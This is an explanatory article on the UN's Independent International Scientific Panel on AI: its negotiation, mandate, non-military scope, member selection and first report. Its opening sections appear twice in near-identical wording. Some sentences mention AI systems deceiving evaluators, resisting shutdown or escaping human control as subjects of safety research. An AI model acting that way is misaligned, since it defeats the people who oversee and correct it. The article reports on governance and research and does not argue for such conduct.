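# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as a route for scientists

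## How the Panel and the Global Dialogue were created and what they may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a body of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence for the 193 member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, where each member state has a vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where the Panel presents its report and governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly appointed the Panel's first members in February 2026 for three years. They elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

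Bodies like the Panel are called science-policy interfaces. Their members review existing research rather than run experiments, judge how strong the evidence is and where researchers disagree, and report this in a form that a minister's staff can use. Governments then decide what to do. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to a UN committee that has assessed the effects of atomic radiation since 1955 and has left safety standards to other agencies. The best-known body to follow this model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that both critics and supporters were quick to call the new Panel an "IPCC for AI", though the Panel resembles the IPCC more in its task than in its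 design. The Panel can assess only work that its members can read, so it cannot consider a safety researcher's results if they stay inside a company.

### From an advisory report to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. In September 2024 the member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and left the terms of reference to later talks.

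Those talks began in January 2025 under two co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, and the early drafts were very different from the result. The March draft proposed two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project that follows digital negotiations. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. By mid-May the draft had a single panel of 40 and, above it, a new organ of governments called the "Plenary on AI". CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Plenary as meeting twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, give it input and elect half of the committee that would choose the Panel's members. Three weeks later both the Plenary and the committee had been dropped. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution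 for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a new process in which the Secretary-General would draw up a list of 40 names after an open call and the Assembly would appoint them.

On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and her Spanish colleague, put a fourth revision under silence procedure, meaning that it would stand unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon (letter, Chan Valverde, 2025). The Assembly adopted a somewhat different text by consensus almost six weeks later, so presumably a delegation had objected.

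Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In his June 2026 article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that his side wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. The Plenary in the May draft looks like the link he means, though he does not name it. He says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. He reports wide agreement that the Panel should be independent of the large technology companies.

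Statements from the day of adoption support him on the main point. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but recalled that it had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and a strong intergovernmental framework. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

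*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary written in mid-June by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, preferred the May draft because an appointment committee would have overseen the choice of members. It called the June draft "a clear regression" towards control by states. The Group of 77 could not support the June draft either, because it wanted member states to have the primary role. Both complaints make sense, since the June draft removed the standing organ through which governments could have steered the Panel but left the choice of members to the Secretary-General and a vote of governments.

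The developing countries did gain something on nominations. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), promised due consideration to nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final text mentions only nominations from member states.

### What the Panel may do

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, sets out nearly all of the Panel's powers in its first numbered paragraph. The Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in the form of one summary report a year that must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. The Panel may therefore report that a method of testing AI systems misses deceptive behaviour, and how often, but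 may not recommend that governments require a better method.

Under the resolution, the Panel produces a yearly report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". A brief is a shorter paper on one issue. Read strictly, the wording makes briefs part of the report, but the Panel reads it more broadly, as permission to publish them separately between reports, and nobody seems to have objected. Because AI safety moves so fast, this may be the most useful phrase in the resolution, though Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the report.

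The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may form working groups and "consult informally with external experts". Apart from publishing research, such consultation is the only way the resolution offers for scientists who are not members to contribute. The resolution does not provide for a call for evidence, outside authors or external review. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, so the members review the report they write. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and stakeholders outside its membership, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*.

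At that meeting, the co-chairs gave the Assembly the first of their updates, which take place up to twice a year "to hear views". Each country had three minutes to speak, and each group of countries had five. Governments can press the Panel at these updates and at the Global Dialogue, but the resolution gives them no power over the Panel's drafts.

The resolution contains no rules for how the Panel should reach decisions, settle disagreements or approve a text. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on an expansive set of principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), the record of a meeting held shortly before the Panel began work, calls for clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making authority. The Panel has to write those rules itself. This gives its members unusual freedom, but a government that dislikes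 a finding can attack the procedure behind it on the grounds that no government agreed to it.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The March draft had named three UN bodies to provide this support, including the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), but the June draft removed the names. Oweke says that member states did not want to give ODET the secretariat and preferred to draw on an inter-agency group, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. ODET still coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from the UN's telecommunication and education agencies. Its formal role is to help the Panel. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

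### The non-military limit

The tightest restriction on the Panel's subject matter is in the preamble, and it became stricter during the negotiations. In the third revision, which the United Nations published in June 2025, the clause described only the resolution as one that "focuses on" the non-military domain. In the final text, the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" are "limited to the non‑military ...". Global Partners Digital feared that such a limit would exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses, and Chatham House raised the same question.

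In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. It also placed the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". The report does list chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors among the questions on which the evidence is still too thin, and notes that AI is lowering the expertise such misuse requires. It also discusses cyberattacks at some length, including the point that a model able to find software flaws helps attackers and defenders equally. The Panel's scope therefore depends on who is using AI and for what purpose. For example, it covers help with a pathogen when a private group seeks it but not when an army does, though the model and the laboratory test may be identical.

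Most technical safety research is still within the Panel's scope. Whether an AI system deceives its evaluators, resists shutdown or escapes human control does not depend on who runs it, and the report covers all three. But researchers cannot use the Panel as an outlet for work on autonomous weapons, AI in targeting or state weapons programmes. I think this also excludes some of the hardest questions about loss of control, such as whether rivalry between armed forces leads states to deploy AI systems before anyone can reliably stop them.

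## How the Panel and the Global Dialogue were created and what they may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a body of 40 experts who review research on artificial intelligence for the member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. The Panel presents its report at this meeting. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 for three years, and they elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

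Bodies like the Panel are called science-policy interfaces. Their members review existing research rather than run experiments, judge how strong the evidence is and where the field disagrees, and summarise this in a form that a minister's staff can use. Governments then decide what to do. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) traces the model to a UN committee that has assessed the effects of atomic radiation since 1955 and has left safety standards to other agencies. The best-known body to follow this model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that critics and supporters alike were quick to call the new Panel an "IPCC for AI". The label fits the Panel's task better than its design. The Panel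 can assess only work that its members can read, so it cannot consider a safety researcher's results if they stay inside a company.

### From an advisory report to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary expert group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the group proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. That September the member states took up both proposals in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and left the terms of reference to later talks.

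Those talks began in January 2025 under two co-facilitators, Costa Rica and Spain, and the early drafts were very different from the final resolution. CADE, a civil society project, tracked the drafts as they came out. Its *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes a March version with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. By mid-May the draft had a single panel of 40 and a new organ of governments, the "Plenary on AI". According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Plenary would meet twice a year, give the Panel input and elect half of the committee that chose the Panel's members. Three weeks later both the Plenary and the committee had been removed. Under the new draft, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution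 for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would propose 40 names after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them.

On 17 July the co-facilitators put a fourth revision under silence procedure, which means that a text stands unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The letter from Chan Valverde (2025), Costa Rica's co-facilitator, and her Spanish colleague set the deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. A delegation presumably objected, because the Assembly adopted a somewhat different text by consensus almost six weeks later.

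Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In his June 2026 article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that his side wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. He seems to mean the Plenary in the May draft, though he does not name it. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, but he reports wide agreement that the Panel should be independent of the large technology companies.

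Statements from the day of adoption support his main point. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but said it had pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and for a strong intergovernmental framework. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

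*Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the human rights group Global Partners Digital, prefers the May draft, under which an appointment committee would have overseen the choice of members, and calls the June draft "a clear regression" towards control by states. The Group of 77 could not support the June draft either, but because it wanted member states to have the primary role. Both complaints make sense, since the June draft removed the standing organ through which governments could have steered the Panel but left the choice of members to the Secretary-General and a vote of governments.

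The developing countries did gain something on nominations. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for due consideration of nominations from member states "and other nominations". The final text refers only to nominations from member states.

### What the Panel may do

The first numbered paragraph of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out nearly all of the Panel's powers. The Panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in the form of one summary report a year that must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It may therefore report that a method of testing AI systems misses deceptive behaviour, and how often, but may not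 recommend that governments require a better method.

The resolution provides for a yearly report from the Panel, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". A thematic brief is a shorter paper on one issue. Read strictly, the phrase makes the briefs part of the report, but the Panel reads it more broadly, as permission to publish briefs separately between reports. This may prove the most useful phrase in the resolution because AI safety moves so fast, though Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the report.

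The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. Members may form working groups and "consult informally with external experts". Apart from publishing research, such consultation is the only way the resolution gives scientists outside the Panel to contribute. The resolution contains no call for evidence, outside authors or external review. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing, so the same people write and check the report. Bengio told the Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel might set up a mechanism for consulting outside experts and stakeholders, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*.

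The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and that meeting was the first of these updates. Each country had three minutes to speak, and each group of countries had five. Governments can press the Panel at these updates and at the Global Dialogue, but they have no power over a draft.

The resolution does not specify how the Panel should settle disagreements or approve a text. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on an expansive set of principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". Participants in a meeting held as the Panel was about to start wanted clear rules on authorship, review and decision-making authority, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). The Panel has to write those rules itself. This gives its members unusual freedom, but it also allows a government that dislikes a finding to attack it on the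 grounds that no government agreed to the procedure behind it.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The March draft named three UN bodies to provide this support, including the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), but the June draft removed the names. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to ODET and preferred to draw on an inter-agency group, because UN agencies compete with one another for mandates and money. ODET still coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from the UN's telecommunication and education agencies. The secretariat's formal role is to help, and the United Nations states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN review or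 approval.

### The non-military limit

The tightest restriction on the Panel's subject matter is in the preamble, which limits its work to the non-military domain. The third revision, which the United Nations published in June 2025, said only that the resolution "focuses on" that domain. The final text extends the limit to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". Global Partners Digital feared that a limit of this kind would exclude many dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses), and Chatham House raised the same question.

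In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out military applications of AI and lethal autonomous weapons. It also placed the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". But it listed chemical and biological misuse by non-State actors among the questions on which there is still too little evidence, and noted that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a bioengineered agent. It discussed cyberattacks at some length, noting that a model able to find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. The Panel's scope therefore depends on who uses the AI and for what purpose. It covers help with a pathogen for a private group but not for an army, even though the model and the laboratory test may be identical.

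Most technical safety research remains within the Panel's scope despite the exclusion of military AI. Whether an AI system deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown does not depend on who runs it, and the Panel has covered both, along with loss of control, where humans cannot reliably direct or stop an autonomous system. Researchers cannot use the Panel as an outlet for work on autonomous weapons, AI in targeting or state weapons programmes. The exclusion probably also covers some of the hardest questions about loss of control, such as whether military rivalry leads states to field systems before anyone can reliably stop them.

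Diplomats discuss military AI elsewhere in the UN. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the Secretary-General has published a first report on the subject and that talks on autonomous weapons now take place in New York as well as Geneva. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the first UN gathering of its kind, held in Geneva in June 2026, which was an "informal exchange" between governments and non-governmental organisations rather than an assessment of research.

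### Speed against consent

In the IPCC and the biodiversity platform IPBES, governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence. At the IPCC, 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | The Panel | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2025 | 1988 | 2012 |
| Length of a cycle | one year | six to seven years | three years |
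| Who sets the rules of procedure | the Panel | a plenary of governments | a plenary of governments |
| Who reviews drafts | the members, with outside experts if they choose | experts and governments | experts and governments |
| Who approves the summary | the members | governments, line by line | governments |

One argument for the Panel's design is that AI changes too quickly for long assessment cycles. In its first report, the Panel cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double between ten and eighteen times in a six-year cycle, and a safety assessment would describe systems that nobody used any more. The other argument is for independence from governments. Velasco and colleagues warn that line-by-line approval brings political negotiation into a scientific summary and lets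 governments shape what it stresses or softens. However, long cycles give outsiders time to find mistakes, and a yearly report leaves little time for this.

The argument against publishing reports without government approval is that governments can more easily ignore what they never approved. A delegation that has debated a sentence and accepted it will find it hard to disown in later negotiations. For this reason, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written during the talks, proposed that a council of governments approve the yearly report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The council could also have amended the report's language by the same majority, "to encourage political buy-in". The member states did not adopt this proposal.

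The objection is serious, but approval alone does not explain the IPCC's influence. In 1988 the Assembly was already asking for elements of a possible climate convention, and the IPCC's first report, two years later, became the basis for negotiating one, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025). The radiation committee sets no standards, but Velasco and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its assessments to shape them. Both bodies produced assessments that others needed for a specific task. The Panel has the Global Dialogue, but no treaty talks or standard-setting agency to report to.

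### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a forum for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned. The Assembly set seven themes, including safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, human rights, open-source models, and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The programme consists of a plenary meeting with a segment for senior government representatives, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Two co-chairs, appointed by the President of the General Assembly, choose the main topics and write a summary. After a launch meeting in September 2025, the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of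 the UN's telecommunication agency. The second is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development.

The Global Dialogue makes no rules, and the United Nations describes it as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that as late as July 2025 the draft still called for governments to negotiate a declaration on AI governance. The adopted text has a much weaker provision, under which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas". The Group of 77 had wanted a clear outcome, while Global Partners Digital had wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated between states.

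The common understandings then go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028, with possible results ranging from talks on an international legal instrument to the end of both bodies. The Panel's first 40 members serve until February 2029, so the decision should come during their terms.

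## The selection of the first 40 members

The UN opened applications for the Panel on 25 September 2025, the day of the Global Dialogue's launch meeting, and closed them on 31 October. Scientists could apply without a sponsor, but UN employees could not apply. The *Open Call for Candidates* asked for an online form and a CV of no more than three pages, in English, and anyone who sent only one of the two was ineligible. The post is unpaid.

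Applicants needed "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields", and the UN listed dozens of fields that would count. The first group, core AI research, included "reliability, safety & alignment". Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Safety researchers could therefore apply as technical specialists, without presenting their work as ethics or policy. But safety was one item in a list that also included agriculture, drug development and smart cities.

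The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and ODET, all UN bodies, reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, called this an "independent review", but it was hardly independent of the UN, since the same three bodies staff the Panel's secretariat. According to the United Nations, it first assessed all candidates' expertise, then chose 40 by considering the mix of disciplines, geography, gender and levels of development, with due consideration to nominations from member states. The call did not weight these criteria, so unsuccessful applicants cannot tell whether the reviewers doubted their work or already had enough people with similar backgrounds.

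Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that the candidates were chosen for their globally recognised expertise, with geography and gender also considered (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February.

### The odds

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, so about 1 in 65 was selected. This average is a poor guide to an individual applicant's chances, because the UN General Assembly had ruled that no more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation. Americans, for example, were in effect competing with each other for at most two places.

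The 40 members hold 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. A candidate from a country with few applicants faced less competition from compatriots but had no guarantee of a seat, since around a hundred countries with applicants have no member. The UN's account of the process does not give the number of applicants from each country, so readers cannot work out the odds for a particular nationality.

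The nationality cap applies regardless of where people work. Eight of the 40 are or were on the faculty of universities in the United States, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists only two of them as Americans. It lists the other six under Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. The affiliation cap limits how many members a large institution can have. Two members, Adji Bousso Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova, are at Princeton, according to Princeton University's *Two Computer Scientists Named to U.N. Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, and two more are at ETH Zurich, so neither university could have had a third. Both caps probably restrict AI safety more than most fields, because so much of the research comes from a few American and British institutions.

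### Applying through a government

The resolution provided for "due consideration" of state nominees, so scientists could apply to the Panel either on their own or with their government's backing.

Algeria organised the second route through its universities. Its ambassador to the UN, Amar Bendjama, sent the call to Algeria, and the University of Jijel published a letter setting out the procedure. Each regional conference of universities was to supply at least seven applications, and the national research directorate ten, by noon on 20 October. A senior official at the higher education ministry would then validate the applications before the candidates filled in the UN's form. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* described the same "national validation step", followed by final submission on the UN platform.

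An Algerian scientist who followed these instructions had to be ready eleven days before the UN's deadline and get an official's approval, which the UN did not require. The UN's call allowed Algerians to apply directly, though employees of public universities may not have felt free to do so. In return, a validated candidate could hope for the consideration that the resolution promised to state nominees. No Algerian is on the Panel, but with only 40 places, this is little evidence of whether the screening helped or hurt.

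The UN's list of members does not show which of them were nominated by a government. Andrei Neznamov of Russia was, according to Ukraine's delegate at the Assembly. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the Panel even though their government voted against the appointments. A nomination may help, but a scientist can evidently join even if their own government opposes the appointments.

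### Fields and employers

Nineteen members are women and 21 are men. About three quarters have a university post, some alongside another job. Most are computer scientists. The others include a philosopher of technology (Mark Coeckelbergh), a specialist in children's rights online (Sonia Livingstone), a physician who became chief AI officer of a health organisation (Bilal Mateen) and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (Leslie Teo). Several members work on applications far from the usual safety debates. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, for example, is a physicist who measures and models radiation in space.

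Four members work for large American technology companies: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-owned bank. Others have founded companies. CTV News reported that Guterres said all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", but critics later raised corporate employment as a conflict of interest. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the companies with the most advanced models and a good deal of unpublished safety research.

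The UN's short biographies connect only three of the 40 directly with research on AI safety or alignment:

- Yoshua Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that he founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report.
- Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. She works on AI engineering and responsible AI, and contributes to "national and international AI safety efforts".
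- Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University is a less clear case. Her posts are in machine learning and societal computing, and her biography mentions neither safety nor alignment. Several other members are similarly hard to classify: Tuka Alhanai works on robust machine learning, Lior Rokach works on machine learning for cybersecurity, and Balaraman Ravindran founded a centre for responsible AI in Madras. A biography of two or three sentences is a poor guide to a career, and a generous count of safety researchers might reach eight or ten. Even so, only a small minority of the members mainly study how advanced AI systems could escape control or deceive their users.

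This is roughly what one would expect from the selection rules. The Panel must cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks, and the UN was also balancing disciplines and regions. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the most prominent academics in AI safety, is not a member, but he may not have applied, so his absence is not evidence that the reviewers undervalued the field. The members elected one of the three, Bengio, as co-chair when they first met on 3 March.

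Yao, Xin and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai, in *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI*, saw the list as evidence of "a notable shift toward diversification in global AI research", with developing countries challenging the dominance of Europe and North America. The list is weak evidence for this, because the UN had to choose a geographically balanced group whether or not research itself had become more balanced.

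### The two Chinese members

China and the United States have two members each. China's members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, both run institutes backed by a local government and a university, and have spent much of their careers close to industry.

Song heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up in 2019. Some English accounts also call him president or dean of the university, probably because of a translation error. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), he co-leads a national standards group on humanoid robots and leads China's working group on high-performance computing and AI in BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies. The university also credits him with "advocating for Chinese perspectives" in international discussions of AI policy.

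His institute advises the state and helps to start companies. UNIDO's *Yijing Wang*, a speaker profile from the UN's industrial development agency, describes the institute as a response to President Xi Jinping's vision for AI and lists more than 40 major policy consultations and joint work with Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime. By August 2025 the institute had incubated over 30 companies, which had raised more than 6 billion yuan (about $835 million), according to *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China’s Plan* (Zhang, 2025). In the same interview, Song said that he wanted China to help countries such as Brazil build "sovereign AI" on open-source models, and he called cooperation between China and the United States pivotal.

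Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the e-commerce group's computing arm, after working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, which is sponsored by the provincial government and had 2,200 employees when he was appointed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang appoints Alibaba Cloud's founder as director*. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and of the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body.

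Wang also has a role in China's AI diplomacy. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a committee of about 170 AI specialists with Wang as chief expert. Jiang and Cao (2024) report in *Wuzhen Summit* that the committee was to help promote China's perspective on how the world should govern AI, though its members included foreigners such as the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. Wang was still presiding over it on 6 November 2025, six days after applications to the UN closed, according to China Daily (2025). In an interview the month after his appointment to the UN panel, he argued that the race with the United States mattered less than which country contributed more to the world (China Daily, *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry*, 2026). He thought China could contribute most because its developers release the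 weights of their models (the trained parameters that let others run them).

It is unclear whether the Chinese government nominated either man. Shanghai Jiao Tong University mentions the open call in its announcement but does not say who put Song forward, and the UN's biographies do not mention nominations. A government nomination would not be surprising given their posts.

China backed the Panel's creation in July 2025, while the terms were still under negotiation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* that September, Ma (2025) welcomed the resolution, endorsed the UN as the main channel for AI governance and said that the field could not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". In *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) called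 for advancing the Panel and the Global Dialogue to produce "practical outcomes". In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* in August 2026, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, also endorsed the UN as the main channel and said that AI must always remain under human control. But China has not relied on the UN alone. In July 2025 it proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Sun described as established.

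Like all members of the UN Panel, Song and Wang serve in a personal capacity, not as delegates. They cannot commit the Chinese government to a finding, and it can reject a report that both of them helped to write. Their membership also does not oblige Chinese companies to share test results. By contrast, governments nominate the representatives on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. China's representative there was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*.

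Members who serve in a personal capacity still keep their institutional ties. Both Chinese members depend on institutions that the Chinese state supports, and a reader may reasonably wonder how freely they could endorse a finding that embarrassed the state. The same question applies to Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and in a milder form to Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The two Chinese seats do provide a regular setting in which well-connected Chinese experts and Western safety researchers have to agree on a text. They are less promising as a link to Chinese research on AI safety, since neither man's UN biography mentions the subject. The closest item in Song's record is a proposal for international safety requirements for humanoid robots.

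### The vote and the American objection

The Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointment of the members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

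Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, objected that the UN had gone well beyond its mandate and competence by creating the Panel. She said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". In the American view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

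The complaint about regulation does not apply to the Panel, which cannot set or recommend rules. The fear of authoritarian influence is more reasonable, given the positions that some members hold, but people from many countries would have to accept any distortion of the report. The complaint about transparency is the strongest. The UN's account of the selection lists the criteria, the number of applications and the three reviewing bodies, but it does not explain how those bodies compared candidates or how much a state's nomination counted.

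A more open procedure would probably not have won American support, however. The United States had already opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance at a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The UN opened the call for candidates the next day.

Ukraine abstained because of one candidate, Neznamov. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about him, citing his links to Russian institutions and his job at a state-owned bank as a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39.

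Other delegations responded to the United States mostly by regretting that a vote had been held. Uruguay did so for the Group of 77 and China, and credited the Secretary-General with seeking broad geographical representation. Mexico praised the list's "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. China, speaking for itself, asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and other countries including Ukraine, called on the members to protect the Panel's independence. The United Kingdom urged the 40 members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those rules.

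## The first report: who wrote it and how safety research entered it

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, four months before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members met for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa told journalists they had written the report "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations' transcript of the briefing. The report has 58 pages and 386 references, and includes figures up to May.

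Bengio described to the Assembly on 19 June how the members had organised the work, according to the United Nations' transcript. They divided the subject among seven working groups:

- AI science
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights and democracy
- culture, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

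Members ranked the working groups and chose which to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After Madrid, an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group made urgent decisions.

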